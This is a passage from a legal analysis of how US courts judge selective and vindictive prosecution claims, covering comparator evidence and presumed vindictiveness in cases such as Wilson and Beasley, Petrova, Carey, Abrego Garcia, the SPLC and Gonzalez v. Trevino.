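Requiring individual comparators is sound in principle, since prosecutors charge people and not movements. But it puts a defendant at a disadvantage when the other side's offenders are anonymous. Police may have failed to identify them for a neutral reason, such as masks, or because they made little effort. A comparison limited to named people cannot distinguish between the two. Rundo would have lost even with better comparators, because the court also found insufficient evidence of an improper motive.

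### Arson at a protest

Five months later, the Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to defendants from the other side of politics. In May 2020, during the protests after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, Nathan Wilson and Christopher Beasley allegedly burned a police car in Santa Monica, California. President Trump and his attorney general, William Barr, had blamed the violence at the protests on anarchists and antifa and promised prosecutions. Barr later encouraged federal prosecutors to bring charges even where state charges could apply. Wilson and Beasley argued that the government had singled them out because it believed they held anti-government views.

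The defence wanted the comparators to be everyone whom the local US attorney's office could have charged with arson under federal law. The government wanted only the other people accused of arson at the Floyd protests. The trial judge, Fernando Olguin, rejected the government's set because everyone in it belonged to the group that the defendants said the government was targeting, so the set could not show how prosecutors treated anyone else.

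The disparity looked enormous when measured against the defence's comparators. The office had brought four arson cases over the Floyd protests, compared with two in the previous ten years and nine in the decade before that. The protest cases were its first stand-alone arson charges since 2007. Between 2010 and 2019, people reported an average of 3,500 arsons a year in the area, and authorities prosecuted 559. State prosecutors must have handled nearly all of those. Olguin concluded that the US attorney's office had known about far more serious fires and not pursued them, and he ordered discovery. The government said it would appeal rather than hand over the records, so he dismissed the indictment.

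The Ninth Circuit reversed both decisions. Forrest pointed out that the comparators were known to share only the crime and the district with the defendants. The evidence did not show which of the other fires federal prosecutors could have charged, which had damaged government property, or which suspects had criminal records. There was also no evidence for Olguin's assumption that the other arsonists were outside the supposedly targeted group. Forrest compared the case with *United States v. Turner* (1997), in which the same court rejected statistics on race in crack cocaine cases because they did not account for gang membership, the focus of the investigation.

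The 3,500 annual fires are a weak comparator set without more facts about them. The federal charge covered vehicles belonging to organisations that receive federal money, and most of the fires probably involved no such vehicles. But the government's set was no better, because it removed the contrast that the defendants needed. The most useful comparators would have been people who burned police cars or similar property for non-political reasons and against whom there was equally good evidence. There may be very few such people, because Wilson and Beasley allegedly appear in a three-minute video of the fire, and Beasley posted footage of it on Facebook.

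Patrick Bumatay, one of two judges who wrote separately, argued that the defendants also had no evidence of a discriminatory purpose, because a government may choose to concentrate on political violence. In his view, Trump and Barr had condemned rioters for what they did and used words such as "antifa" only to identify them. He said *Steele* was different because the census protesters' speeches and pamphlets were lawful and separate from their offence, whereas burning a car is violence even if the arsonist means it as a protest.

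James Donato replied that the constitutional protection is just as strong when the crime is violent. Prosecutors may pursue violent people, but not only those whose politics the government dislikes. The two judges' positions are compatible if prosecutors charge violent people of every political persuasion. It is hard to tell whether a label like "anti-government extremist" selects people for their violence or for their opinions. People who committed similar violence in support of the government would be the best comparators for answering that question.

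Donato agreed that Wilson and Beasley had not shown enough, but he did not want the ruling to become a checklist. He stressed that statistics alone might sometimes justify discovery and that the defendants could try again with better evidence.

### The frog embryos

Petrova's case is useful here because the two sides argued at length about who her comparators were, though she was not a political opponent in the ordinary sense. Her selective prosecution claim concerned her status as a foreign researcher at Harvard on a J-1 exchange visitor visa, and her vindictive prosecution claim concerned a lawsuit against her detention.

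After the embryos were found at the airport, a customs officer cancelled her visa and immigration authorities detained her. She sued for her release. On 2 May 2025, after the court scheduled a hearing, the national headquarters of Homeland Security Investigations asked its Massachusetts office to open a criminal investigation. Prosecutors filed a smuggling charge ten days later, two days before the hearing. In June they offered to resolve the case without a trial if she withdrew her immigration claims, left the country and stayed away for five years. She refused, and a grand jury indicted her for smuggling and two other offences.

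Prosecutors wanted to compare Petrova only with people who had done almost exactly what they accused her of. Those people would have exchanged texts with colleagues beforehand, hidden research samples in two bags, failed to declare them, and produced them only after denying to a customs specialist that they were carrying biological material. Their reason was that they had considered all these facts when they decided to charge her. If courts accepted that reasoning, prosecutors could defeat any comparison by listing enough details of the defendant's conduct.

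Dein found the comparison "too narrow" in April 2026 and ordered discovery. She left the exact limits of the comparator set for a later stage. For discovery, it was enough that Petrova had offered evidence that other travellers who failed to declare comparable materials had not faced felony charges. That evidence included a statement from a lawyer with 35 years' experience in customs work, who said he had never seen a smuggling prosecution of someone whom customs officers had not even processed for failing to declare an item.

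*Defendant Kseniia Petrova's Response to Government's Objections* (Fick, Marx and Barsky, 2026) argued that, at the discovery stage, anyone who had failed to declare an item at the airport qualified as a comparator, even a tourist with an Eiffel Tower magnet. It also accused prosecutors of building disputed facts into their own comparator set, which assumed that the preserved embryos were "biological" material and that Petrova knew it. Both were among the points that a trial would have to decide.

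The U.S. government's *Government's Reply to Defendant's Response* (2026) criticised the customs lawyer's evidence because he had said he knew of no similar prosecution, but had not shown that he knew of anyone who behaved similarly and was not prosecuted. Prosecutors insisted that Petrova identify "even one" such person whom customs officers had caught. This was a strong point, because prosecutions may be rare only because the conduct is rare. But the defence's complaint about disputed facts was also sound. A fairer comparison group would probably lie between the two proposals, such as travellers caught with undeclared samples or farm products who had first denied having them.

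Petrova's evidence might well have failed in the Ninth Circuit. Like Wilson and Beasley, she had evidence that the charge was unusual but had not identified anyone who escaped it. She had more evidence than they did about how her case began, including the referral from headquarters, and Dein treated some of those facts as evidence of both selective and vindictive prosecution.

Schumer reports that the district judge, Leo Sorokin, found some evidence for both kinds of claim when he upheld Dein's order in October. According to Manganis (2026), in *US Atty Video Lets Harvard Researcher Probe Motive*, Sorokin also said that a video of the US attorney, Leah Foley, announcing the charges could be "objective evidence" of vindictiveness. In it, Foley said that the law had no exception for educated people "with a pedigree" and criticised the *New York Times* for publishing an essay by Petrova.

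In November the government dropped the case instead of handing over the records. The Harvard Crimson's *Federal Prosecutors Move to Drop Criminal Charges Against HMS Researcher Kseniia Petrova* (2026) reported that prosecutors asked for a dismissal that would bar them from bringing the charges again, and complained that they would otherwise have to disclose non-public information about border inspections. Sorokin granted the request without a hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times. The dismissal is weak evidence of bias, because the disclosure order was broad enough to make the prosecutors' complaint plausible. But it does mean that a looser standard at the discovery stage can decide a case before anyone compares the files.

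### When nobody is similar enough

Each similarity that a court requires between a defendant and a comparator rules out an innocent explanation for why only the defendant was charged, but it also excludes some of the people whose cases might have shown that explanation to be false. If a court requires enough similarities, no one will qualify as a comparator for any defendant.

In Petrova's case, the U.S. government cited a newspaper article in which every scientist interviewed said they always declared their samples, and suggested that she might be the only one who had concealed them. If so, she had no exact comparators, and her selective prosecution claim would fail under a strict definition of a comparator, whatever the government's motive. Senior politicians and officials are more likely than most people to lack exact comparators. Only a handful of living people have run the FBI, so requiring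 comparators to have held the same office would leave Comey with almost none.

One way to decide which conditions to keep is to look at what officials treated as important before the case began. Petrova had requested the written customs policies on when to refer a seizure for criminal prosecution. If those policies required officers to refer travellers who lied about what they were carrying, a comparator should have lied too. If they did not distinguish between samples in one bag and samples in two, the number of bags should not matter. Policies written before the dispute are harder for either side to tailor to its argument, although defendants may need a discovery order to see unpublished ones.

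For a defendant who truly has no comparators, Donato suggested a more modest step in the arson case. A judge who finds the evidence sufficiently disturbing can ask prosecutors to explain why they brought the charge, without ordering any documents. Donato thought this would have been reasonable for Wilson and Beasley, given the long gap since the office's last stand-alone arson case and the public statements by Trump and Barr. Even a misleading answer would commit prosecutors to a reason that the defence could check against later evidence.

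## Vindictive prosecution: comparing a case with its own history

A defendant who cannot find comparators may still be able to claim vindictive prosecution, meaning punishment for exercising a right such as appealing, suing the government or criticising it in public. The judge asks whether prosecutors would have brought the case if the defendant had not exercised that right. The baseline for answering this is usually the earlier history of the same case.

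The claim rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. Chief Judge James Boasberg explained how it works in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Jan Carey*, an opinion from January 2026. A defendant can try to prove actual vindictiveness, meaning that the prosecutor really did want to punish the exercise of a right. This is very hard without something close to a confession. The alternative is to rely on circumstances:

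1. The defendant shows that the circumstances create a "realistic likelihood" of vindictiveness.
2. The judge then presumes that the charge was vindictive, and the government must give objective reasons for it, such as evidence that it did not have before.
3. If the government gives a good enough reason, the defendant can try to show that it is a pretext.
4. If the government fails to rebut the presumption, the judge can dismiss the charge.

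To get discovery, defendants in most courts that have considered the question need "some evidence" of vindictiveness, the same standard as for selective prosecution.

### Three Supreme Court cases

The presumption began with *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974). Jimmy Perry, a prisoner in North Carolina, fought with another inmate, and a lower court convicted him of misdemeanour assault. State law entitled him to a completely new trial in a higher court. When he asked for one, the prosecutor obtained a felony indictment over the same fight. Perry pleaded guilty to the felony, but the Supreme Court still ruled in his favour. It did not require evidence that the prosecutor had acted out of spite, because the fear of a heavier charge could itself deter people from appealing.

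The prosecutor's first charging decision served as the baseline. He had charged the fight as a misdemeanour and brought a heavier charge only after Perry appealed. The Court allowed for cases in which the prosecutor could not have brought the heavier charge earlier, for instance because the victim died after the first trial.

In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the link between the right and the charge was even clearer, yet the defendant lost. Kentucky charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison if Hayes pleaded guilty, and warned that he would otherwise seek an indictment under a repeat-offender law that carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, and the prosecutor sought the indictment. The Supreme Court repeated that punishing someone for doing what the law allows is "a due process violation of the most basic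 sort". But it held, by five votes to four, that hard bargaining over a plea is not punishment if the defendant is free to refuse the offer. A heavier charge can therefore be lawful even if the prosecutor would not have brought it had the defendant not exercised a right.

*United States v. Goodwin* (1982) explains why courts rarely apply the presumption before trial. Goodwin faced misdemeanour charges after a traffic stop and asked for a jury trial. A prosecutor then obtained a felony indictment. The Supreme Court refused to presume vindictiveness, because prosecutors are often still learning about a case before trial and may not have settled on the right charge. Defendants also make many requests at that stage, so almost any new charge would follow the exercise of some right. After a trial, prosecutors have normally learned what they need to know, so an increase in the charges is more suspicious.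 Goodwin could still have tried to prove actual vindictiveness.

Under the ruling, a first charge is a poor baseline while it is still provisional. A judge can learn more from an earlier decision if officials had the relevant facts when they made it.

### Unusual charges

Two appeals courts found enough evidence before trial to presume vindictiveness in cases where the government had treated fairly ordinary conduct in an unusual way. In *United States v. Meyer* (1987), police had arrested protesters outside the White House, and those who insisted on a trial instead of paying a small sum to end the matter faced an additional charge. The District of Columbia's federal appeals court applied the presumption. The facts were simple and the government had known them from the start, so prosecutors could hardly say they were still learning about the case. The protesters who paid also showed how the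 government treated people who did not ask for a trial.

The defendant in *United States v. Adams* (1989) had sued her employer, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for discriminating against her. The commission is the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The government later charged her with tax crimes, and she alleged that a lawyer at the commission had goaded the Justice Department into prosecuting her in revenge. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the prosecution unusual enough to let her investigate how it had come about.

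A judge who calls a prosecution unusual is relying on some idea of what is usual, even if nobody has counted cases. Suppose prosecutors charge 2% of people who make a certain kind of error on their tax returns. If they charge someone who has just sued the government, the low rate suggests that something unusual led to the case. But the rate doesn't show that the lawsuit was the cause, since the defendant may have owed far more tax than the others. Timing, statements and internal messages can help show whether it was.

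How much the protected act must have contributed to the charge is disputed. A footnote in *Goodwin* refers to a charge that results "solely" from the exercise of a right. Boasberg thought a literal reading made little sense, because people charged out of spite have often committed the offence, as Perry had. He followed several appeals courts that ask whether the prosecution would have happened without the protected act. A guilty defendant can win under that test, whereas under the "solely" test the government could say in almost any case that the evidence of guilt was at least part of its reason for prosecuting.

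### The flag and the fire

Boasberg was deciding a claim by Jan Carey, who had served in the Army for 20 years. The Constitution protects flag burning as speech, but in August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to prosecute people who broke other laws while desecrating the flag. Carey responded the same day by burning a flag in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. Prosecutors charged him with two misdemeanours for lighting the fire.

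Police body cameras had recorded officers discussing the order at the scene. One officer found it on his phone and showed a colleague. The supervising officer said the president had signed an order that "says we're arresting him".

There was also an ordinary reason to charge Carey: he appeared to have poured alcohol on the flag and lit it on the ground, with people nearby and nothing to put the fire out. Boasberg compared this with a 2018 National Park Service permit for burning a combined Nazi and Confederate flag in the same park. The permit required a metal bin, fire extinguishers and a fenced perimeter of 20 feet. The comparison helped the government because it showed that Carey had ignored reasonable precautions. It would have been more useful to compare him with people who lit similarly careless fires in Washington's parks for no political reason, but the opinion includes no information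 about how prosecutors treated them.

Boasberg found that the order created a presumption of vindictiveness and that the dangerous fire was enough to rebut it. In his circuit, the government's burden at this step is "minimal". But the order and the officers' remarks suggested that the fire might be a pretext, so he let Carey pursue the claim further. The docket in NACDL's *United States v. Carey*, part of a case tracker for defence lawyers, shows that the government asked to drop the charges permanently in March 2026, before he had decided whether the prosecution was vindictive.

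### A closed file, reopened

The prosecution of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran man living in Maryland, is the fullest recent example of a case compared with its own history. The government deported him in March 2025 despite a court order that barred his removal to El Salvador. He sued, and judges ordered the government to facilitate his return. It brought him back only after a grand jury indicted him for smuggling migrants.

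Judge Waverly Crenshaw threw out the indictment on 22 May 2026. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *United States of America v. Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia* (2026), includes a detailed timeline. These are the main events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Tennessee troopers stop Abrego Garcia for speeding and pass information about the stop to federal agents |
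| 22 December 2022 | Homeland Security agents in Baltimore open an investigation |
| 15 March 2025 | The government deports him to El Salvador |
| 24 March | He sues |
| 1 April | The Baltimore agents close their investigation, reporting that they have "accomplished all goals" |
| 10 April | The Supreme Court agrees that the government must facilitate his return |
| 17 April | The Baltimore agents reopen their investigation |
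| 27 April | A senior Justice Department official contacts Robert McGuire, the acting US attorney in Nashville, about a key witness |
| 29 April | McGuire begins drafting charges |
| 21 May | A grand jury indicts Abrego Garcia |
| 6 June | He arrives back in the United States |

Federal agents had known about Kilmar Abrego Garcia's traffic stop for more than two years, and no one had charged him. They reopened the file a week after he won in the Supreme Court. On the day he returned to the United States, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told Fox News that the government had started investigating him after a Maryland judge questioned the decision to deport him. Judge Crenshaw treated this statement as confirmation of what the dates suggested, that his court challenge to the deportation had prompted the investigation.

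Law & Crime reported that the judge had found a realistic likelihood of vindictiveness in October 2025, which gave the government the burden of explaining the prosecution. At a hearing in February 2026, the government called two witnesses, but not Blanche or the agent who had reopened the investigation.

The government's main explanation was that it had found new evidence. Its most important witness was Jose Hernandez-Reyes, the registered owner of the vehicle, who had an earlier conviction for helping to transport migrants illegally. He said he had paid Abrego Garcia to drive about 600 people a year. Crenshaw held that new evidence must be something the government could not have found earlier with reasonable effort, and that it must justify the change in the government's position. He contrasted this case with one in which a laboratory finished matching a gun to a robbery only after prosecutors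 had filed the first charges. Here, agents could have questioned Hernandez-Reyes at any time after the traffic stop, and the video of the stop had existed since 2022.

The government also said McGuire had made the decision independently. Crenshaw rejected this too, finding that the Justice Department's leadership had supervised the case closely. Without direct evidence, he did not find actual vindictiveness, but he dismissed the indictment because the government had failed to rebut the presumption.

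The dates make this history look clearer than it is. The agents closed their file because Abrego Garcia had left the country, not because they had concluded that the evidence was weak. His expected return was a possible reason to reopen it, unrelated to punishing him for suing. McGuire's explanation, which he had heard second-hand, was that the Baltimore office was receiving requests for information and needed an open case to handle them. The best test of these explanations would be how often Homeland Security reopens files on other deported people who are about to return, though there may be too few of them to calculate a rate. The government could at least have called the agent to testify, and its failure to do so made the innocent explanations harder to believe. The two years before the deportation are also a better baseline than the 16 days the file was closed, because Abrego Garcia was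 within reach during those two years and nobody charged him.

If Hernandez-Reyes was telling the truth, Crenshaw's rule about new evidence may keep a serious crime from ever reaching a jury because officials had a bad reason for looking into it. But Hernandez-Reyes had asked for immigration help in return for his cooperation, and the government later moved him to a halfway house, which an agent called atypical for someone in his position. A rule that accepted any evidence found after the reopening would also protect officials who do what Jackson feared, choosing a person and then searching for an offence.

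The government gave notice of appeal in June (WTOP, *DOJ to appeal dismissal of human trafficking charges against Maryland man*, 2026) and filed its brief with the Sixth Circuit on 17 August. In the brief, prosecutors argued that Blanche had been describing a legitimate wish to protect the public and confirm what the government had already said about Abrego Garcia's crimes (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Department pushes to revive criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia*, 2026). They also argued that nothing in the interview suggested the charges were "solely" retaliation, repeating the word from the *Goodwin* footnote (WTOP, *DOJ asks appeals court to reinstate human smuggling case*, 2026). The appeal was still pending at that point.

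### The Southern Poverty Law Center

Four days after Crenshaw's ruling, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) asked a judge in Alabama to dismiss the charges against it. Its motion cited his opinion about two dozen times, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Targets Seize on Abrego Garcia's Vindictive Prosecution Win*. The SPLC is a civil rights group that monitors the far right and has often criticised Trump. A grand jury had indicted it in April 2026 for fraud and other offences. Prosecutors said it had misled donors about paying informants inside extremist groups and deceived banks about the accounts it used for the payments.

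The SPLC's lawyers said that the FBI and the tax authorities had investigated the case in 2019 or 2020 without bringing charges, and that the government reopened it after officials in Trump's second administration began attacking the group. According to the motion described in CBS News' *Southern Poverty Law Center seeks dismissal of criminal charges*, prosecutors requested no new documents and interviewed no current employees in the period before they announced that they would seek an indictment.

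Judge Emily Marks denied the motion and refused discovery on 7 August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center* quotes her finding that the group had not produced "some evidence" of the essential elements of its claim. She accepted that Trump had criticised the SPLC, but found that his statements did not show hostility by the US attorney whose office brought the case. She wrote that connecting the two would "stack speculation upon conjecture", as quoted in All Rise News' *'Crazy uncle theory'*.

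Critics replied that there was evidence of a connection. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had written to the US attorney's office about a whistleblower's allegation that Aakash Singh, an aide to Blanche, had ordered the office to rush the indictment through despite serious concerns about the strength of the case. Singh was also the official who had contacted McGuire about Hernandez-Reyes. All Rise News noted that Marks did not discuss the allegation in her ruling. It also pointed to a remark by Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, that her grudge against the SPLC was "personal".

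The allegation about Singh was second-hand and came through a political opponent of the administration, so it would be weak proof that the prosecution was vindictive. But a defendant asking for discovery needs only some evidence, and this allegation concerned the decision to charge. It deserved an answer, even if Marks had good reasons to give it little weight.

The SPLC's claim was weaker on timing than Abrego Garcia's. The group had criticised Trump for years, so there was no single protected act from which to measure a change. Prosecutors reopened the inquiry under a new administration, and new administrations often change enforcement priorities for lawful reasons. A useful baseline would show whether prosecutors also reopened old fraud inquiries into charities that had not criticised the president. The Justice Department also argued that if public criticism were enough to support a claim,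 anyone could prepare a defence against future charges by criticising the government.

The strength of the charges doesn't show whether a prosecution is vindictive either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the claim that the SPLC defrauded donors extremely weak. It considered the bank charges much stronger, because federal law punishes almost any false statement made to influence a bank. A law that broad gives prosecutors many possible defendants, so even if the SPLC were guilty, that would not explain why they chose to charge it.

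States United's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center* reports that after the ruling, prosecutors obtained another indictment in August that added a former senior SPLC official as a defendant. At the end of the month, a judge refused to give the SPLC a separate trial and postponed the joint trial from 5 October to 1 February (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge Rejects Leftist Group's Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO*).

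### Whose motive counts

Crenshaw and Marks differed most on whether a superior's motive matters if the prosecutor who brought the charge did not share it. The Justice Department told Crenshaw that McGuire, a career prosecutor who felt no hostility towards Abrego Garcia, alone decided to indict him. On appeal it argues that even if Blanche was hostile, that is irrelevant because McGuire brought the charges.

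There is a reasonable argument for this position. Presidents and their appointees talk about many people, and most of their remarks have no effect on prosecutors. If hostility anywhere in the government could defeat a charge, someone with powerful enemies would be harder to prosecute than an ordinary person who had done the same thing. A rule limited to the charging prosecutor's motive is also simple to apply.

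A test limited to the prosecutor's own motive would also be easy to evade. A hostile official could order an investigation, collect the evidence and pass the file to a prosecutor who bore the defendant no grudge. *Adams* already weighs against such a test, because the person who allegedly wanted revenge was a lawyer at another agency, and the Sixth Circuit still allowed discovery into whether that lawyer had caused the prosecution.

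The government relied on *Bragan v. Poindexter* (2001), in which the same court accepted that a new prosecutor's independence had removed the taint of earlier misconduct. That prosecutor had not discussed the case with his predecessors, had investigated it himself and was completely free to decide. McGuire's position was very different. Internal emails show that Singh called the case a top priority, asked for a draft complaint by five o'clock the next day and told the team to keep the plans quiet "until we get clearance". McGuire said he did not know what Singh meant by that and believed the decision was his own. He also knew of a memorandum in which the attorney general threatened to discipline lawyers who delayed or impeded the department's mission. The head of McGuire's criminal division, who had recommended in writing against charging Abrego Garcia and warned that the case might look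 vindictive, resigned on the day of the indictment.

Crenshaw reasoned that nobody would have called McGuire without the reopened investigation, and that McGuire would not have sought an indictment without that call. He therefore did not need to find that McGuire was lying about his motives. Boasberg reasoned similarly about the flag case. He found it hard to believe that prosecutors would feel free to defy the president's order by declining to charge someone the police had already arrested for burning a flag.

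The most workable test probably asks what the hostile superior did and whether it changed the result. Under that test, Trump's insults would not be enough to taint the SPLC case, as Marks held, but an order from Singh to rush the indictment could be. But a defendant usually needs internal records to prove such an order. In the Sixth Circuit, a defendant who shows a realistic likelihood of vindictiveness can get discovery and a hearing. That court reversed a trial judge in 2023 for refusing them, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee explained in an earlier ruling in Abrego Garcia's case. Singh's emails were among the exhibits at the February hearing. The SPLC never reached that stage, so any similar emails about its case remain in the government's files.

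In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supporting the SPLC, the Society for the Rule of Law also urged the court to consider the wider context, saying that the administration had publicly directed the prosecution of perceived adversaries and replaced career prosecutors who resisted. Such evidence makes an improper order more plausible in any one case. But it applies equally to every critic the government charges, including those it would have charged anyway, so it can't replace evidence about the particular decision.

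### A more discreet government

The successful claims depended heavily on what officials said in public and how quickly they acted. In a headnote to Boasberg's opinion, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Executive Order Banning Flag-Burning Jeopardizes Flag-Burner's Prosecution for Illegal Fire Lighting* (2026) notes that without the executive order, it would have seemed much more likely that prosecutors charged Carey only for the fire. Carey was protesting the order, so he probably would not have burned the flag without it. But if the president had given the same instruction privately, a flag burner charged over a similar fire would have had far less evidence of retaliation.

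Abrego Garcia could have faced the same difficulty. Officials could have waited a year before reopening his file, given their instructions by telephone and declined all interviews. The traffic stop, witness, indictment and motive could all have been the same, but Crenshaw would have had a long delay to consider and little evidence connecting the charges with the lawsuit. McAdams expected prosecutors to learn from selective prosecution cases not to admit their reasons, and rulings like Crenshaw's give them another incentive to keep quiet.

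Defendants also need to know the history of their own cases. Abrego Garcia's lawsuit had a public docket, the SPLC knew about the earlier inquiry because investigators had interviewed people, and Comey's lawyer could point to the earlier declinations in the leak case. Other defendants may never learn that an agency once considered their conduct and decided to do nothing. If the government first takes an interest in someone after that person becomes an opponent, there is no earlier decision to compare with the charge, so the defendant has to show how the government treated other people.

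## Legal rules that accept looser comparisons

Under the federal criminal standard, a defendant needs closely matched comparators and proof of a bad motive. Some other rules on unequal enforcement allow weaker evidence about comparators, and some do not require a bad motive. European judges can find a political purpose without comparing the claimant with anyone.

### Arrests that police rarely make

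Russell Bartlett sued two Alaska state troopers, alleging that they had arrested him in retaliation for what he said. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because the troopers had probable cause. It held that people who sue over a retaliatory arrest must normally prove that the officers lacked probable cause. Officers often have good reason to consider what a suspect says, since an angry speaker may also be a threat, so it is hard to tell whether the speech or the suspected offence led to the arrest.

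The Court made an exception for offences that police usually ignore, using jaywalking as its example. Jaywalking is common at many junctions but rarely leads to arrest, so if officers arrest a vocal critic of the police for it, the fact that he jaywalked does little to explain the arrest. He can continue his case if he has "objective evidence" that police did not arrest similarly situated people who had not engaged in the same sort of speech.

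The arresting officer's statements and motives are irrelevant until the plaintiff has met the exception. In a selective prosecution case, by contrast, a prosecutor's admission might make comparators unnecessary. After meeting the exception, the plaintiff in an arrest case must show that his speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the arrest. The officers can still win by proving that they would have arrested him anyway.

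### The councilwoman's survey

Sylvia Gonzalez won a council seat in Castle Hills, a small Texas town, in May 2019. Her first act was to help collect signatures for a petition to remove the city manager. After a heated council meeting, the mayor asked her for the petition, and she found it in her own binder. She said she had not put it there intentionally. A private attorney who led the investigation concluded that she had probably broken a state law against intentionally removing a government record. She spent an evening in jail, and the district attorney later dropped the charges.

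Gonzalez sued, accepting that the police had probable cause. To show that the arrest was unusual, she reviewed ten years of felony and misdemeanour data for the surrounding county. She found 215 felony indictments under the same law, typically for making or using fake government identification. Others involved fake cheques, hidden evidence of a murder or cheating on government exams. Every misdemeanour case concerned fake social security numbers, driving licences or green cards. Nobody had been charged with trying to steal a document like the petition.

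In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a federal appeals court decision that had rejected Gonzalez's survey because she could not name anyone who had mishandled a petition and escaped arrest. The Court sent the case back, holding that a demand for "virtually identical and identifiable comparators goes too far". Its only explicit limit was that the evidence be objective, and her survey was. The Court reasoned that if nobody has ever been arrested for certain conduct, it is more likely that some officer has seen it and let it pass, especially if the law is old and the conduct is not new.

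That inference depends on how many people have done the same thing, which the survey could not measure. Suppose police normally arrest half the people who take an official document. If only two people have done it, there is a one-in-four chance that police arrested neither, so the lack of arrests is weak evidence. If ten people have done it, the chance that police arrested none of them falls to about one in a thousand. Prosecutors in Petrova's case made a similar objection to the customs lawyer who had never seen a comparable smuggling charge. In *Gonzalez*, the Court treated such evidence as relevant but left the lower courts to decide whether Gonzalez's was enough.

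Three justices agreed with the result but disagreed about how far it went. Samuel Alito warned that any arrest is the first of its kind if the conduct is described narrowly enough, and he wanted evidence as strong as that in the jaywalking example. He would also have excluded evidence that bears only on motive, such as police surveillance of the plaintiff's house. Ketanji Brown Jackson would have allowed judges to consider unusual arrest procedures and suspicious timing. Brett Kavanaugh thought the survey didn't address Gonzalez's real argument, which was that she had taken government records by accident. People who steal such records do get arrested, he wrote.

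Kavanaugh's objection shows that the comparison depends heavily on how the offence is described. "Removing a government record" is broad enough to include serious theft, while few cases other than Gonzalez's would fit "putting a petition in one's own binder". Her category, a nonbinding or expressive document, falls between them. She chose it after her arrest, which is a reason for caution, but the contrast with fake identity papers would hold under most reasonable definitions.

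Bidwell and Jaicomo (2024), who represented Gonzalez, read the ruling broadly to mean that any objective evidence of retaliation now suffices. The town settled in 2025. According to KSAT's *I feel like I can breathe again* (2025), Gonzalez received $500,000, and the town agreed to help create a statewide training programme on retaliation against speech.

Later courts have still rejected weak comparisons. Daniel and Shatina Grady walked inside a police perimeter during a search for a gunman in Michigan, ignored more than a dozen orders to move back and loudly questioned the officers' authority. They sued over their arrest while criminal charges were pending, and a jury later acquitted them. For comparison, they cited quieter neighbours whom the police had left alone. Judge Hermandorfer (2026), in *Grady v. Cratsenburg*, called the exception a kind of control experiment and rejected the comparison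 because the neighbours had stayed outside the perimeter and disobeyed no orders. She also wrote that Gonzalez's survey had satisfied the exception, which goes further than the Supreme Court did.

The exception could matter to local politicians. Niki Frenchko, a county commissioner in Ohio, was the only member of her party in the county government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, sheriff's deputies arrested her during a public meeting after she had criticised the sheriff. An appeals court found that the deputies had probable cause, but it told the lower court to decide whether she could prove they would not have arrested similarly situated people, WFMJ reported in *Appeals court rules deputies had probable cause to arrest Trumbull commissioner*.

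The Gonzalez ruling offers much less to someone in Comey's position. The law Gonzalez sued under covers state and local officials, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow similar retaliation lawsuits against federal officers. Prosecutors are also generally immune from lawsuits over their charging decisions. A successful plaintiff wins money, but the ruling does not stop a prosecution.

### Chalk and spray paint

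A dispute over street slogans in Washington was mainly about proof of motive. In the summer of 2020, people protesting against the killing of George Floyd painted and chalked "Black Lives Matter" messages across the city. On 1 August, police arrested two people at a small anti-abortion protest for chalking "Black Pre-Born Lives Matter" on a pavement. The same city law forbids both kinds of marking. The protest's organisers, the Frederick Douglass Foundation and Students for Life of America, sued the city.

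In *Frederick Douglass Foundation, Inc. v. District of Columbia*, Judge Rao (2023) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a selective enforcement claim has two elements. The plaintiffs must have been similarly situated, in the respects that matter, to people against whom the city did not enforce the law, and the unequal enforcement must have violated a constitutional right. The First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids officials to favour one viewpoint over another, whatever their reasons, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove a discriminatory motive.

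The difference decided the appeal. The plaintiffs' equal protection claim over the same events failed because they had not plausibly alleged hostility to their views. Their complaint mentioned 22 other arrests under the law in the second half of 2020 but did not suggest that these mainly involved opponents of abortion. The free-speech claim survived because a city can violate the First Amendment by exempting one favoured message while enforcing the law against everyone else.

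Rao also concluded that *Wayte* did not defeat the claim, because finding quiet draft resisters would have been difficult and costly, whereas police in Washington had allegedly watched people paint the streets.

This approach suits offences that consist of expression, such as Comey's seashell post. It might not help a critic of the president charged over a mortgage form, because the form expresses no viewpoint. Other courts may not follow the approach. Rao acknowledged that the First Circuit thought some proof of intent was probably necessary, though that court did not decide the question.

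When plaintiffs don't have to prove motive, their case depends more on the comparison. The appeals court relied on the requirement that comparators be similar to keep judges from second-guessing ordinary police decisions. The plaintiffs lost on that requirement in February 2026, when Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who also heard Carey's flag-burning case, ruled for the city in *Frederick Douglass Foundation, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (2026). He refused to consider general claims about lax enforcement that summer and examined three particular events.

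The closest match was a protest outside the Chamber of Commerce on 16 August:

| | Anti-abortion protest, 1 August | Chamber of Commerce protest, 16 August |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Chalk on the pavement | Spray paint on the street |
| Protesters | About 20 | Dozens |
| Police | About 30 | About two dozen visible |
| Traffic | Street closed | Street open, with officers between the crowd and the cars |
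| Mood | No sign that an arrest would cause violence | Some protesters angry at the police |
| Arrests for marking | Two | None |

Boasberg found that officers making an arrest on 16 August would have had to leave the line separating the crowd from traffic, and might have provoked violence. Either concern could justify not arresting the painters, and one material difference is enough to disqualify a comparator. He also noted, in discussing another event, that police had repeatedly warned the anti-abortion group not to mark the street.

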